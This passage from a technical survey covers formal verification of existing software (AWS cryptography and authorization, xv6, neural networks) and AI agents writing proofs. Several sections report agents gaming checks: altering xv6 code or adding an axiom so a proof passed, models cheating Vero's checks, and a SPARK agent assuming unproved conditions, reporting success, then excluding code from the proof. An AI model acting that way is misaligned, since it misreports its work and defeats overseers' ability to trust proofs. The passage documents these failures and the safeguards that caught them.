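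One of the first targets was HMAC, an algorithm that lets the receiver of a message detect tampering. It combines a secret key *K* and a message *m* using a hash function *H*:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ *opad*) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ *ipad*) ‖ *m*))

Here *opad* and *ipad* are fixed constants, ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and ‖ joins two strings. The standard defines HMAC for a whole message, but s2n receives messages in pieces and updates a stored state *s* with each one. The proof therefore needs the following rule for any two pieces *a* and *b*:

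update(update(*s*, *a*), *b*) = update(*s*, *a* ‖ *b*)

By induction, the result then does not depend on how the network divided up the message. Galois checked the induction in the proof assistant Coq and used its own largely automatic tool, the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), to compare the C code with a detailed specification. SAW could not do induction, so it checked the rule above only for three key sizes and six message sizes for each of six hash functions, 108 combinations in all. This part of the proof is bounded, but each check covers every possible key and message of the given sizes.

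The HMAC proof took about three months of engineering. Amazon then added it, and similar proofs for a random-number generator and the opening exchange of TLS, to the tests that run automatically after every change. In roughly the first year, the system reran the proofs 956 times, and people had to update them three times. Many of the changes that triggered a rerun did not touch the proved code, but the burden was still far lighter than the one seL4's developers faced. This was partly because Galois arranged the specifications in layers, with the most stable at the top. The HMAC standard had changed only once since 2002, so a change in the code usually affected just the bottom layer, where SAW could often redo the proof automatically. For instance, adding a field for logging required no update to the proof as long as the field did not affect the calculation.

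Maintaining the proofs took more work as they covered more code. Joey Dodds (2020) reports in *Verification is Engineering* that the AWS code Galois had proved grew from about 200 lines to nearly 3,000 within three years, bringing a "huge increase" in the work of maintaining proofs. Galois also turned real changes to s2n's HMAC code into a training task, *Proof Maintenance Exercises*. According to AWS slides (2024), every change to AWS LibCrypto, a larger cryptographic library, must pass all the proofs, and about 16 of the 616 changes proposed in 2023 (2.6%) were proof repairs. AWS calls this a reasonable effort, though the count does not include the time each repair took. The slide's last entry is "LLM?", and the chapter on xv6 describes what AI agents have since done to repair proofs.

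Mike Dodds of Galois warns in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) that a proof that blocks a release for no good reason is likely to get switched off. To avoid this, the proofs have to finish within the time that developers allow for tests, generally less than an hour and often less than 20 minutes. Galois also added tests that insert realistic mistakes into s2n and confirm that SAW still detects them, which protects against the kind of gradual decline that SDV's users complained about. A November 2025 copy of the s2n source still contains the memory-safety proofs that AWS made with CBMC, and according to s2n's *CBMC Proof Infrastructure*, the system checks them against every proposed change.

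### Proving optimised code, or replacing it

AWS LibCrypto is closer to ordinary legacy code than s2n is. Galois proved memory safety and functional correctness for some of its code, which is a mix of C and assembly. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* describes that code as identical to Google's BoringSSL and very similar to OpenSSL, from which it descends. Mike Dodds reports that verifying two algorithms, one for encryption and one for hashing, took experienced engineers about nine person-months.

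In Dodds's experience, existing systems are "dramatically more difficult" to verify than systems built for verification. One reason is optimisation. A cloud service may call one cryptographic routine billions of times, so programmers have added dozens or hundreds of small improvements over the years. Each one takes the code further from the obvious way of writing it, and the verifier needs a small theorem to show that the result is still the same. Another reason is that a few steps that do not suit the tool take most of the effort, and existing code contains more of them because it was not written with the tool in mind. Galois had to extend SAW for almost every project. Dodds does not give figures for comparable systems built for proof, so this is an informed opinion from a company that sells such work.

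AWS proved some of LibCrypto in place, but it replaced the code for the large-number arithmetic behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The replacement, s2n-bignum, is a new library that AWS engineers wrote by hand in assembly and verified in a proof assistant. AWS reports that RSA signing became 30% to 80% faster on one of its processors. New code can therefore be both optimised and proved correct, provided that the people optimising it also have to prove each step with a proof checker.

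### Recovering the rules of the authorization engine

Amazon's customers write policies that state who may do what with their data. An authorization engine checks each request against these policies and allows or denies it. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) reports that more than 200 AWS services use the engine, which makes a billion decisions a second. The old version was written in Java and had been in service for about ten years. By 2019, its maintainers found it hard to be sure that a complex change would not accidentally affect some customer.

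The team first considered proving the Java code correct, but the available tools did not work well with the way it handled exceptions and modified data in memory. The tools' specification language also could not be executed, and the team wanted to run its specification against the old engine. It therefore decided to write a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in annotation-based prover, and translate that into Java.

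The new engine had to behave just like the old one, which meant the team first had to find out what the old one did. It read the Java code and the public and internal documentation, and wrote a simple model without any optimisations. In slightly simplified form, the top level of the specification is:

- If any policy statement that matches the request denies it, the answer is an explicit denial.
- Otherwise, if any matching statement allows it, the answer is to allow it.
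- Otherwise, the answer is an implicit denial.

The details took more work. For example, a policy may use the pattern photo-\*.jpg, where the star stands for any characters. The specification defines matching recursively. If the pattern starts with a star, followed by the rest of the pattern *p*, then a text *t* matches in either of two cases:

*p* matches *t*, or the whole pattern \**p* matches *t* without its first character.

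In the first case the star matches no characters, and in the second it matches one. This is easy to read, but a program that followed it literally could try the same combinations repeatedly, and its running time could grow exponentially.

The team ran the old engine's tests on an early version of the model, then generated policies and requests and compared the model's answers with the old engine's. Purely random requests were of little use because they rarely matched a policy and both programs denied them, so the team wrote generators that made matches likely. After about three person-months, this testing had exposed 13 differences, all of which the team corrected in the model. The team also proved 52 properties that people expected the specification to have, such as that a denial always overrides any permission.

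Another of these statements is that two stars in a row mean the same as one. By the definition, \*\**p* matches *t* if \**p* matches *t*, or if \*\**p* matches *t* without its first character. In the second case, we can assume by induction that the statement is true for the shorter text. Then \**p* matches the shorter text, so by the definition it also matches *t*. Thus \**p* matches *t* in both cases. Dafny found this proof without help.

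### What the team proved about the new engine

The engine itself uses faster algorithms than the specification. Its matching method needs time proportional to the square of the input's length in the worst case, and the team proved:

For every pattern and every text, the fast method and the recursive definition give the same answer.

Amazon proved a similar contract for each function in the specification, so the new engine as a whole returns the specified answer for every set of policies and every request. The engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny, with 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe the Java libraries the engine calls, and these descriptions are assumed to be correct.

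The standard translation from Dafny to Java produced slow code that was hard to read. The team wrote its own translator for part of the language, so that engineers who knew the old engine but not Dafny could review the Java that would run. The translator has not been proved correct, so it belongs to the trusted base. The team tested it against the standard translator on randomly generated programs, and found and fixed several bugs.

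The proofs still needed maintenance, even though the team had designed the code for proof. At one stage, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the change seemed irrelevant, and repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The proofs broke because a slight difference in the automatic solver's input could send its search in a different direction. The team measured how much the solver's work varied from one attempt to another, and rewrote the most unstable proofs so that the solver received only the definitions it needed. This cut the number of unstable proof conditions from 41 to 4, but it also meant more work for people. In the part of the engine that handles text, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

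### Comparing both engines on live requests

The proof shows that the new engine matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the old engine. The team could not use regression verification to prove the two engines equivalent, because that would have required a proof about the old Java code, so it relied on testing. Throughout 2023, the new engine ran alongside the old one on real requests. The system used only the old engine's answers and reported any disagreement. The team started with 0.1% of requests and eventually compared all of them.

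This revealed seven more mismatches, all due to errors or omissions in the specification. One arose because the team had deliberately ignored milliseconds in dates and times. They reasoned that nobody could need such precision, since a new policy can take seconds to spread through the cloud. Suppose a policy allows access before 12:00:00.5 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.2. The old engine allows it. An engine that ignores milliseconds treats both times as 12:00:00, so the request is not earlier than the limit and the engine denies it. Such differences occurred in real traffic.

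The team added milliseconds to the specification, and it resolved every other mismatch by changing the specification too. If customers' requests depended on a quirk of the old engine, the new engine had to reproduce it, even if nobody would have designed it that way. Rungta (2024), who worked on the project, called it "absolutely critical" that users should not be affected. If the old engine made an unrecognised mistake, the new specification probably contains it too, in which case the new code has been proved to reproduce it. The owner can at least see the behaviour in the specification and decide to change it.

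The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. That is very strong evidence, but at a billion decisions a second it amounts to less than twelve days of traffic. The comparison could have missed a quirk that matters only at the end of a year, or under a policy nobody has written yet. The new engine took over in early 2024. The team kept the old one running for another month to look for differences, found none, and switched it off.

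Chakarov and colleagues report that the average time for a decision fell by 65%, which makes the new engine almost three times as fast. Some of the gain may come from rewriting ten-year-old code. The proof helped indirectly, because the team could try optimisations such as removing repeated calculations, prove that each one preserved the answer, and release it in the next round of comparison. None of these optimisations introduced a wrong answer. The project took four years. About a third of the effort went into the specification, engine and proofs, a third into the translator, and a third into testing. The paper has 38 authors but does not give the effort in person-years, so readers cannot compare it directly with the effort for seL4 or AWS C Common.

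### PolarSSL, Rust's standard library and SymCrypt

PolarSSL was another widely used implementation of TLS. When Cuoq (2013) wrote *The case for formal verification of existing software*, he was about two weeks from finishing a proof that PolarSSL had no undefined behaviour when used in one specified way. He used Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, and estimated the effort at one person-month. He accepted that seL4's proof was far deeper, but pointed out that a verifier of existing software can choose a program that already has millions of users, who can then install the verified version without changing anything else.

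One person-month is a low figure, and it depends on the narrow goal. Monate describes the general procedure in *Applying formal methods to existing software*. The verifier runs the program's existing tests inside the analyser, fixes the errors that appear, and then gradually widens the tests to cover more inputs. Most of the time goes into fixing all the bugs, and nobody can estimate in advance how long that will take. Monate's company, TrustInSoft, sells such an analyser, but he is cautious about how much it can prove. By his account, the proof of PolarSSL, by then called mbed TLS, applied only to some configurations. He thought full functional correctness was realistic only for very specific critical parts of software developed to be provable.

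Replacing the Rust standard library is hardly an option, because nearly every Rust program uses it. The library contains many passages marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to ensure memory safety without the compiler's help. In 2024, AWS and the Rust Foundation started a public campaign to verify these passages. They divide the work into challenges that anyone can attempt, some with a cash reward. They accept several tools, including Kani, which translates Rust into a form CBMC can check. The campaign is still going on, so the library as a whole does not have a proof.

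Microsoft, by contrast, announced in 2025 that it was rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, from C into Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into the proof assistant Lean, where verifiers prove that it matches a formal version of the published standard. The programmers can write ordinary Rust without knowing Lean. Microsoft can also translate the Rust back into C for customers who cannot use a Rust compiler.

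### What decided between proof in place and replacement

The property to be proved explains a good deal of the difference between these projects:

| Software | Property | Where the specification came from | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS C Common | Memory safety | The C language and the developers | Prove in place |
| PolarSSL | No undefined behaviour | The C language | Prove in place |
| Rust's standard library | Mainly memory safety | The Rust language and the library's documentation | Prove in place |
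| LibCrypto, encryption and hashing | Functional correctness | Published standards | Prove in place |
| LibCrypto, large-number arithmetic | Functional correctness | Mathematics and published standards | Replace |
| SymCrypt | Functional correctness | Published standards | Replace in part |
| Authorization engine | Functional correctness | The old engine's behaviour | Replace |

Every owner in the table whose goal was memory safety kept the existing code. The programming language already defines most of what a memory-safety proof has to show, and small changes to the code are usually enough to make the proof succeed. When the goal was functional correctness, some owners kept their code and others replaced it, even when they had a published standard to work from. Most of those who replaced code also wanted something besides a proof. Microsoft wanted the protection that Rust's compiler gives,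 and faster arithmetic was an obvious benefit of s2n-bignum.

The authorization engine is different because its maintainers wanted the proof itself, so that they could make future changes safely. They replaced the old Java code because the tools of the time could not handle it, not to avoid recovering the specification, since they would have needed one either way. The engine was also fairly small, at under 3,000 lines without its proofs, which made writing a second version practical. Chong and colleagues had code that suited their tool better, because the functions in AWS C Common were mostly short and CBMC works directly on C.

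An error in the specification also has different consequences in the two approaches. If the team had tried to prove the old Java code against a specification without milliseconds, the proof would have failed, and customers would have noticed nothing. The proof of the new engine succeeded, but the engine would have denied legitimate requests if deployed. Amazon could catch the error because it ran the old engine itself and could compare the two engines on every request for as long as it liked. The owner of a railway controller or a reactor's shutdown system has far fewer real events to compare, and the most important ones almost never happen.

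## xv6: AI agents prove an existing kernel

For seL4, PikeOS and SeKVM, people worked out the invariants and guided the proofs, and their time was the main resource these projects used. In 2026, two MIT researchers gave most of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs tools until it completes a task. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a proof about an existing kernel, xv6.

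xv6 is a small Unix-like system for teaching. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly include a file system and device drivers. It runs on several processors at once and accepts interrupts during much of its own work. The verified version of seL4 avoids nearly all of this. Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors, but they did not design it with proof in mind.

### A theorem about what the console may show

The main theorem concerns only what someone outside the machine can observe: the power going on and off, the characters typed at the console, and the characters printed there. Suppose a user starts xv6, waits for the prompt and types `echo hello world`. The only output the theorem then allows is "hello world", or one of a few listed errors, for example if memory has run out. In general form:

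If everything typed so far follows the permitted pattern, then everything printed so far is a legal response to it.

The pattern includes commands that print text, store it in files, and read or search those files, even after a restart. If the user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem allows any output from then on but still guarantees that the kernel's invariants hold.

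This short statement covers a lot of code. For "hello world" to be the only normal output, the kernel has to load the right program, keep other processes from damaging it, and handle every interrupt correctly. The agents also had to verify the programs involved, including the command shell and `echo`.

The theorem applies to the compiled kernel, 8,725 instructions for RISC-V processors, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. The agents therefore also had to prove the compiler's optimisations correct. For example, the kernel finds a process's position *k* in a table of 360-byte records by dividing its distance from the start, 360*k* bytes, by 360. Division is slow, so the compiler instead shifts the distance right by three bits, which gives 45*k*, and multiplies the result by a constant *M*, chosen so that 45*M* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. Because 64-bit arithmetic keeps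 only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴, 45*k* × *M* gives *k*.

The theorem covers only safety, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, much as a scheduler that always idled satisfied seL4's abstract specification. The researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does print. The theorem also does not rule out secrets leaking from one process to another.

The theorem also assumes a particular memory model. A processor's reads may happen out of order, and its writes may reach other processors late, a delay that VCC did not model in 2009. But all writes join a single shared sequence, which keeps each processor's writes in the order it made them. RISC-V's standard rules allow hardware more freedom than this, so the theorem does not cover every RISC-V machine.

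The hardware model belongs to the trusted base. Its largest part is the official RISC-V model, written in a language called Sail. The researchers added memory and devices, then compared the result with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests exposed 35 discrepancies. For instance, their model disk handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes did not. They corrected the model and then had to revise the disk driver's proof to match.

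### Ownership, and the lock that freeproc did not hold

The proof uses concurrent separation logic, which lets a verifier reason about one processor at a time by tracking who owns each piece of memory. Its basic statement is *a* ↦ *v*. This means that address *a* contains the value *v*, and that only the part of the system with this statement in its proof may use that address. The symbol ∗ joins statements about separate pieces of memory. The most useful rule is:

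If running *C* from a state satisfying *P* leads to a state satisfying *Q*, then running *C* from *P* ∗ *R* leads to *Q* ∗ *R*.

*R* still holds after *C* runs because *C* doesn't have permission to access the memory that *R* describes. In the PikeOS example, the contract for moving a thread had to specify that all other threads stayed where they were. This rule makes such a clause unnecessary, because the caller keeps ownership of whatever the function doesn't need.

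Shared data requires locks. Suppose two processors each add one to a counter that contains 5. Both may read 5 and write 6, losing one of the additions. If a lock protects the counter, the lock's invariant is:

Either the lock is free and owns the counter, or a processor holds the lock and the lock owns nothing.

A processor that acquires the lock receives ownership of the counter and must return it when releasing the lock. While the processor holds the lock, the proof can treat reading, adding and writing as if no other processor existed.

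xv6 keeps a record for each process. A lock for each process protects most of its record, but a single lock called `wait_lock` protects the parent field of every process, because changes to parents often involve several processes at once. The function `freeproc` clears the record of a process that is no longer needed. It held the process's own lock and wrote to the parent field without making sure that the kernel also held `wait_lock`.

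The proof needed the statement *parent* ↦ *v* to justify that write, but `wait_lock` owned the parent field, so the proof could not continue. Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not report a crash from this bug, and a test could expose it only if another processor used the field at the wrong moment.

Ownership also exposed a bug that no single function's proof had revealed. Kernel messages and the output of ordinary programs reached the serial port by two paths that used different locks. Each path's proof succeeded by assuming that its lock owned the port's queue. When the researchers combined the proofs, they could not give both locks the same queue. In the real kernel, both paths could check the queue when it had space for one more character, then each add one and overflow it.

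### The other bugs, and the changes to xv6

The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program `grep`. Besides the two above and one in the code that frees files, they were:

| Where | Mistake | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted directories | A process could still look up or create files through one | The kernel stops |
| Links to a file | The count of links could overflow | The kernel stops |
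| Writing to a file | The kernel did not log a block if copying failed partway | Readers see the new data, then later the old data again |
| Starting a program | The kernel did not clear old instructions from the processor's cache | The processor runs code from an earlier program |
| Scheduler | Interrupts came back on too early | A processor sleeps although a process is ready |
| Start-up | The kernel did not turn on a page-table feature it relies on | It fails on hardware that follows the standard |
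| The call `kill(0)` | It marked an unused process record as killed | A later process dies as soon as it starts |
| `grep` | It took a line of 1,023 or more characters for the end of the input | The search stops without warning |

The project also found an error in the official RISC-V model. The model let one processor restore a page-table entry that another had just removed, which blocked a proof about kernel code that was correct. The model's developers confirmed the error.

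Kaashoek and Zeldovich say they changed almost nothing in xv6 apart from fixing bugs. Their other changes were nevertheless real changes in behaviour:

- They removed a keyboard shortcut that listed running processes, because it read the records without taking locks. The original authors had done this on purpose, so that students could use the shortcut after their own code had locked up the kernel.
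- They made the kernel check that a new process number is positive and not already in use.
- They deleted checks that the proof showed to be unnecessary.
- They added `seccomp`, a restricted mode for running unverified programs.

When the code was correct for a subtle reason, the agents had to prove it correct instead of simplifying it. For example, xv6 never checks whether its count of references to an open file overflows. The proof gives each process a fixed number of tokens, one for each file it may have open, and requires a token for every reference. Since the number of processes is also fixed, the count can't grow large enough to overflow.

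### What the proof took

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 102 days |
| Rocq code | About 1.6 million lines |
| Prompts typed by the researchers | 6,058, with a median length of 13 words |
| Agents' running time | 2,153 hours |
| Model subscriptions | Under $3,000 |

*Rocq is the current name of the proof assistant Coq. The cost leaves out rented machines and the researchers' own time. The counts of prompts and hours come from records that lack about 9% of the agents' sessions.*

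Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, 102 days comes to just over half a person-year, compared with more than 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison is inexact because the theorems differ. The xv6 theorem covers several processors, drivers and a file system, while seL4's later proofs cover secrecy. The xv6 researchers also had proof tools that had improved for 17 years since seL4, including a logic that already handled concurrency. But the gap is so large that agents must account for a good part of it.

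Because the subscriptions charge a flat fee, the $3,000 the researchers paid for the models may be well below what the computing cost.

About 725,000 lines of the proof concern the kernel itself, or 109 for every line of its code, compared with about 23 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because xv6's proof is written at the level of individual machine instructions. The agents also wrote out many steps that a person would leave to a general search procedure, because Rocq checks the longer version faster. Annotation ratios are already a poor basis for comparing projects, and they are even less useful for measuring effort when agents write the proofs.

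### What the researchers still had to supply

The researchers' prompts came to about 160,000 words. Most were short instructions to prove a particular function, while the long ones dealt with design. The researchers chose the overall method, the top-level theorem and many of the abstractions. They also had to work out much of the ownership in concurrent code, that is, which lock or function owned what.

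The agents at first described every file system operation in terms of the bytes on disk, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the proofs stalled. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then made them introduce abstract files and directories, and these abstractions let the agents finish the proofs.

Without such guidance, agents sometimes produced more and more material without getting closer to a proof. One agent that had to prove that user programs cannot damage the kernel began stating theorems about all possible instructions and memory contents. The researchers usually let such attempts run for several days, then discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. The solution for user programs was a single invariant. It allows everything a program can change to have any value, and requires that the program leave user mode only through the kernel's handler. This problem and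 two others each took three attempts.

A more worrying failure involved the bug in freeing files. xv6 describes each file on disk in a record called an inode, and counts how many users each inode has in memory. The bug required this sequence:

1. Process A stops using a deleted file. The kernel marks the inode as free on disk, but has not yet reduced its count from 1 to 0.
2. Process B creates a file and receives the same inode, which raises the count to 2.
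3. Process B deletes its file. The count falls to 1, so the kernel does not free the inode.
4. The kernel finishes the operation for process A and reduces the count to 0. It has already done the freeing for A, so it does not free the inode again.

The inode now belongs to no file, but xv6 cannot reuse it until the next restart. An agent was trying to prove correct the function that allocates inodes, which required showing that nothing else could be using a newly allocated one. The bug made this false, but the agent did not recognise the bug. In one attempt it changed the kernel's code to make the proof succeed, and in another it added the statement it needed as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof.

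The researchers caught the first change because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy of xv6. They caught the second because an automatic report listed every axiom the main theorem relied on. Both safeguards take little effort, and any owner who lets agents write proofs would need them.

Neither would have caught the third failure. The agents had proved that the file system survives power cuts, but only by assuming that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The theorem was therefore vacuous, because it did not cover the contents that a power cut actually leaves on the disk. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to file away the finished projects and it replied that this project was unfinished.

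Rocq could not detect the mistake because the proof was valid, so someone had to read the theorem to find it. Reading the final console theorem means understanding about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus 21,000 lines of the official RISC-V model. That is still a serious task, though far smaller than reading 1.6 million lines.

### Proving the kernel again after a change

Because the proof applies to the compiled kernel, even a small edit can move many instructions and invalidate proofs of functions that nobody has changed. During the project, the agents updated the proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. Of the 25 updates that Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the fastest took two minutes. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the programmers had added a check that changed a specification and moved much of the code.

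By comparison, a person needed two or three days to repair seL4's proof after a small local optimisation. However, most repairs to xv6's proof were mechanical, and the researchers do not report how long a major redesign would take. They found that strengthening an existing specification or invariant was the slowest part of the work, because many other files depended on it. Agents therefore make repairs much faster, but a change that affects many invariants is still likely to take much longer than one that affects few, as it did for seL4.

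### Whether the result carries over to larger legacy code

Linux has about 6,000 times as many lines as xv6. The PikeOS team found that effort grew faster than the number of functions, so a proof of Linux would probably cost far more than 6,000 times $3,000. Some commercial kernels are small enough that size does not rule them out. PikeOS had under 10,000 lines, and KCore, the part of SeKVM that needed a proof, had under 4,000 without its cryptographic library. About 265,000 lines of the new proof are not specific to xv6, so a second RISC-V kernel could reuse many of them.

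The people involved may be harder to replace than the tools. Kaashoek knew why xv6's code was supposed to work, and both researchers had spent years verifying file systems. They sometimes explained the reasoning behind the code in their prompts. For example, xv6 limits how many disk blocks one operation may add to its log. Looking up a long path stays within this limit even if other processes delete every directory along the way and the lookup has to record each deletion, because the process that deleted a directory has already put the same block in the log. An agent proved this after the researchers told it to count blocks across operations.

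xv6 is also unusually clean, because its authors wrote it for students to read. It had no customers who depended on the keyboard shortcut or on a quirk in `kill`, and Kaashoek could help get fixes into the official version. A company with an old driver, no surviving authors and thousands of users has none of these advantages.

The evidence so far comes from one project, described by the people who carried it out. They have published the proofs, so others can at least check those. This shows that agents can verify a small, well-understood kernel that already exists, but not that they could do the same for a kernel nobody understands.

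### Specifications that copy the bug

If the code's original developers are no longer available, its owner may want an AI system to recover the specification as well. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A C compiler written by Claude Code contains a function that checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, the function first rejects any word that does not start with one of 16 characters. The list omits the letter *n*, so the function wrongly rejects the keyword `nullptr`.

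When the researchers had Claude Code write a specification from this function, the specification required the function to reject words starting with any other character, so the faulty code satisfied it. FM-Agent, the system they propose, instead derives the specification from what the calling code needs. This produced a requirement that the function recognise all C keywords, which the faulty code does not meet.

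FM-Agent then has a language model reason through each function step by step in ordinary language. If a function seems to violate its specification, FM-Agent generates tests for the whole program and reports a bug only if a test triggers it. It found 522 new bugs in programs of 11,000 to 143,000 lines, taking no more than two days per program.

None of this is a proof. In a preliminary experiment, Claude Code correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases (98.6%). At that rate, 50 independent predictions would all be right only about half the time, so the finding of no bugs could be a mistake by the model. Ding and colleagues also tested the system on programs that agents had written, not on old code. Callers of old code may have adapted to a bug, as some of Amazon's customers had adapted to quirks in its authorization engine, and a specification based on those callers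 could copy the bug.

The xv6 project had some protection against this. Agents wrote many of the function specifications, and the researchers did not check all of them closely, but the final proof would fail if one was wrong in a way that affected the console theorem. The bug in `kill(0)`, however, broke none of the kernel's internal rules, and a specification that described it exactly would have been true. The researchers found it because they thought the resulting specification was strange. An owner who has agents derive specifications and never reads them would miss such a bug.

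### Giving agents the code, or letting them write it

The main advantage of verifying from scratch has been the freedom to choose code that is easy to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from this freedom. Its benchmark contains 43 software projects rewritten in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. The researchers supplied 2,705 specifications. One requires a simple bank to report a balance of zero for a newly created account.

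In one version of the task, the agent received working code and had to prove it. In the other, it had to write both the code and the proof. Each attempt had 90 minutes, and counted as a success only if the agent proved every specification in the project:

| Model | Code supplied | Agent also writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning setting | 25 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 8 |
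| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning setting | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 43 of 172 | 39 of 172 |

The freedom to write the code gave no overall advantage, though it helped in some cases. In five attempts, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a slower, simpler one and proved all 250 specifications, whereas the same agents proved only 201 for the supplied code. But agents usually settled on their code early and spent the remaining time on the proof, even when they got stuck. The seL4 team, by contrast, repeatedly changed its kernel to suit the proof.

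The comparison probably understates the difficulty of legacy code. The supplied code was already in Lean, which suits proofs much better than C does, and the benchmark leaves out concurrent programs. It also includes the specifications, which were the main obstacle for PikeOS. Still, the results suggest that when the specification is ready and the code is clean, current agents are hardly hindered by having to prove existing code without changing it.

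Agents struggled most with organising whole projects. GPT-5.5 at its higher setting proved more than 85% of individual specifications in both versions, but often failed to find the shared invariants that the rest required. In the version where the model wrote the code, the benchmark's checks rejected 14% of the remaining specifications because the model had tried to cheat.

### New software written and proved by agents

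*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a larger attempt to build verified software from scratch. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had agents write and prove security software in SPARK, including encryption libraries and programs for secure network connections. The collection has about 78,000 lines of code, and SPARK's prover proved all 49,280 conditions it generated.

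Most of this software reached only the Silver level, which means it was proved free of run-time errors. The agents proved that some basic routines, such as the AES cipher, compute the right result, but proved this for none of the network protocols. The 49,280 proved conditions are therefore weaker evidence of correctness than the number might suggest.

Philipp estimates that agents reduced human effort 20 to 40 times, based on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM. The agents' version took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable version. The lower figure of 20 accounts for time spent reviewing the work and preparing instructions for the agent. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative.

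His agents also tried to get around the checks. When one could not prove some conditions in another encryption scheme, it had SPARK assume them and reported success. Philipp forbade this, but the agent later excluded parts of the code from the proof. Code that communicates with the operating system sometimes needs to be excluded, so he could not ban exclusions automatically, and a person had to review each one.

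Specifications caused trouble here too, although there was no old code to copy them from. SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, derives its encryption keys by applying a hash function to several values joined in a fixed order:

*hash*(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ *session*)

The agent swapped *H* and *X*. The SPARK prover accepted the program because nobody had specified the order and the swap could not cause a run-time error. The opening exchange with another computer also succeeded because it does not use these keys. The first encrypted message failed in a test against OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program. Philipp could find the mistake this way because an independent program already existed, just as Amazon could compare its new authorization engine with the old one.

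## Neural networks: proofs after training, and training for proof

A neural network is also a program, but its code is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. Its behavior depends on its parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Because no programmer chose the parameters one by one, a verifier can't ask a programmer what they are for.

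A verifier can try to prove a property of an already trained network, much as with legacy code. In certified training, researchers instead train the network so that a chosen property is easy to prove.

### Bounding the outputs and splitting cases

Most networks that researchers have verified consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function in this work is ReLU:

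ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

If *z* is positive, the unit is active and passes *z* on. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

Verifying a neural network usually means proving that every input in some set leads to an acceptable output. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel. The output is acceptable if the correct label still has the highest score. Researchers call this property robustness.

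Consider a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units that both compute ReLU(*x*), and it subtracts one from the other:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

The output is always 0. A tool that tracks only ranges, like the analyser that raised a false alarm about division by *x* − *x* + 1, computes that each unit lies between 0 and 1. It then bounds *y* between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, which is too loose to prove that *y* stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

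One remedy is to split the input range. On each half of the range, the units vary by only 0.5, so *y* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten equal pieces, the bounds shrink to −0.1 and 0.1, which proves the property. But a network with two inputs might need ten pieces per input, or 100 boxes, and one with *d* inputs might need 10*ᵈ*. Splitting can work for a controller with five inputs, but not for an image with thousands of pixels.

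The other remedy is to track how the units depend on *x*. Since *x* is never negative, both units are active and equal to *x*, so *y* = *x* − *x* = 0, and no splitting is needed.

This becomes harder if *x* can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, because the units may be active or inactive. The tool can then enclose ReLU between two straight lines:

α*x* ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2, for any α from 0 to 1

Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

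*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − α*x*.

If α is ½, the terms in *x* cancel and leave *y* ≤ ½. If α is 0 or 1, the bound is only *y* ≤ 1, so the choice of slope matters. By the same argument, *y* ≥ −½. This range is tighter than the −1 to 1 that intervals would give, but still not tight enough.

The tool now splits on whether the units are active. If *x* ≥ 0, both units equal *x* and *y* = 0. If *x* ≤ 0, both units equal 0 and again *y* = 0. The property holds in both cases, so the proof is complete.

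Two units can be active or inactive in four combinations, although two of these are possible here only at *x* = 0. A network with *n* units has up to 2*ⁿ* combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, so a practical tool must rule out nearly all of them in large groups. Branch and bound does this by calculating bounds first and splitting a case only when its bounds are too loose. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools now combine branch and bound with straight-line bounds and run on graphics processors.

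### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of recommended manoeuvres took up more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that this was too much for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 prototype networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

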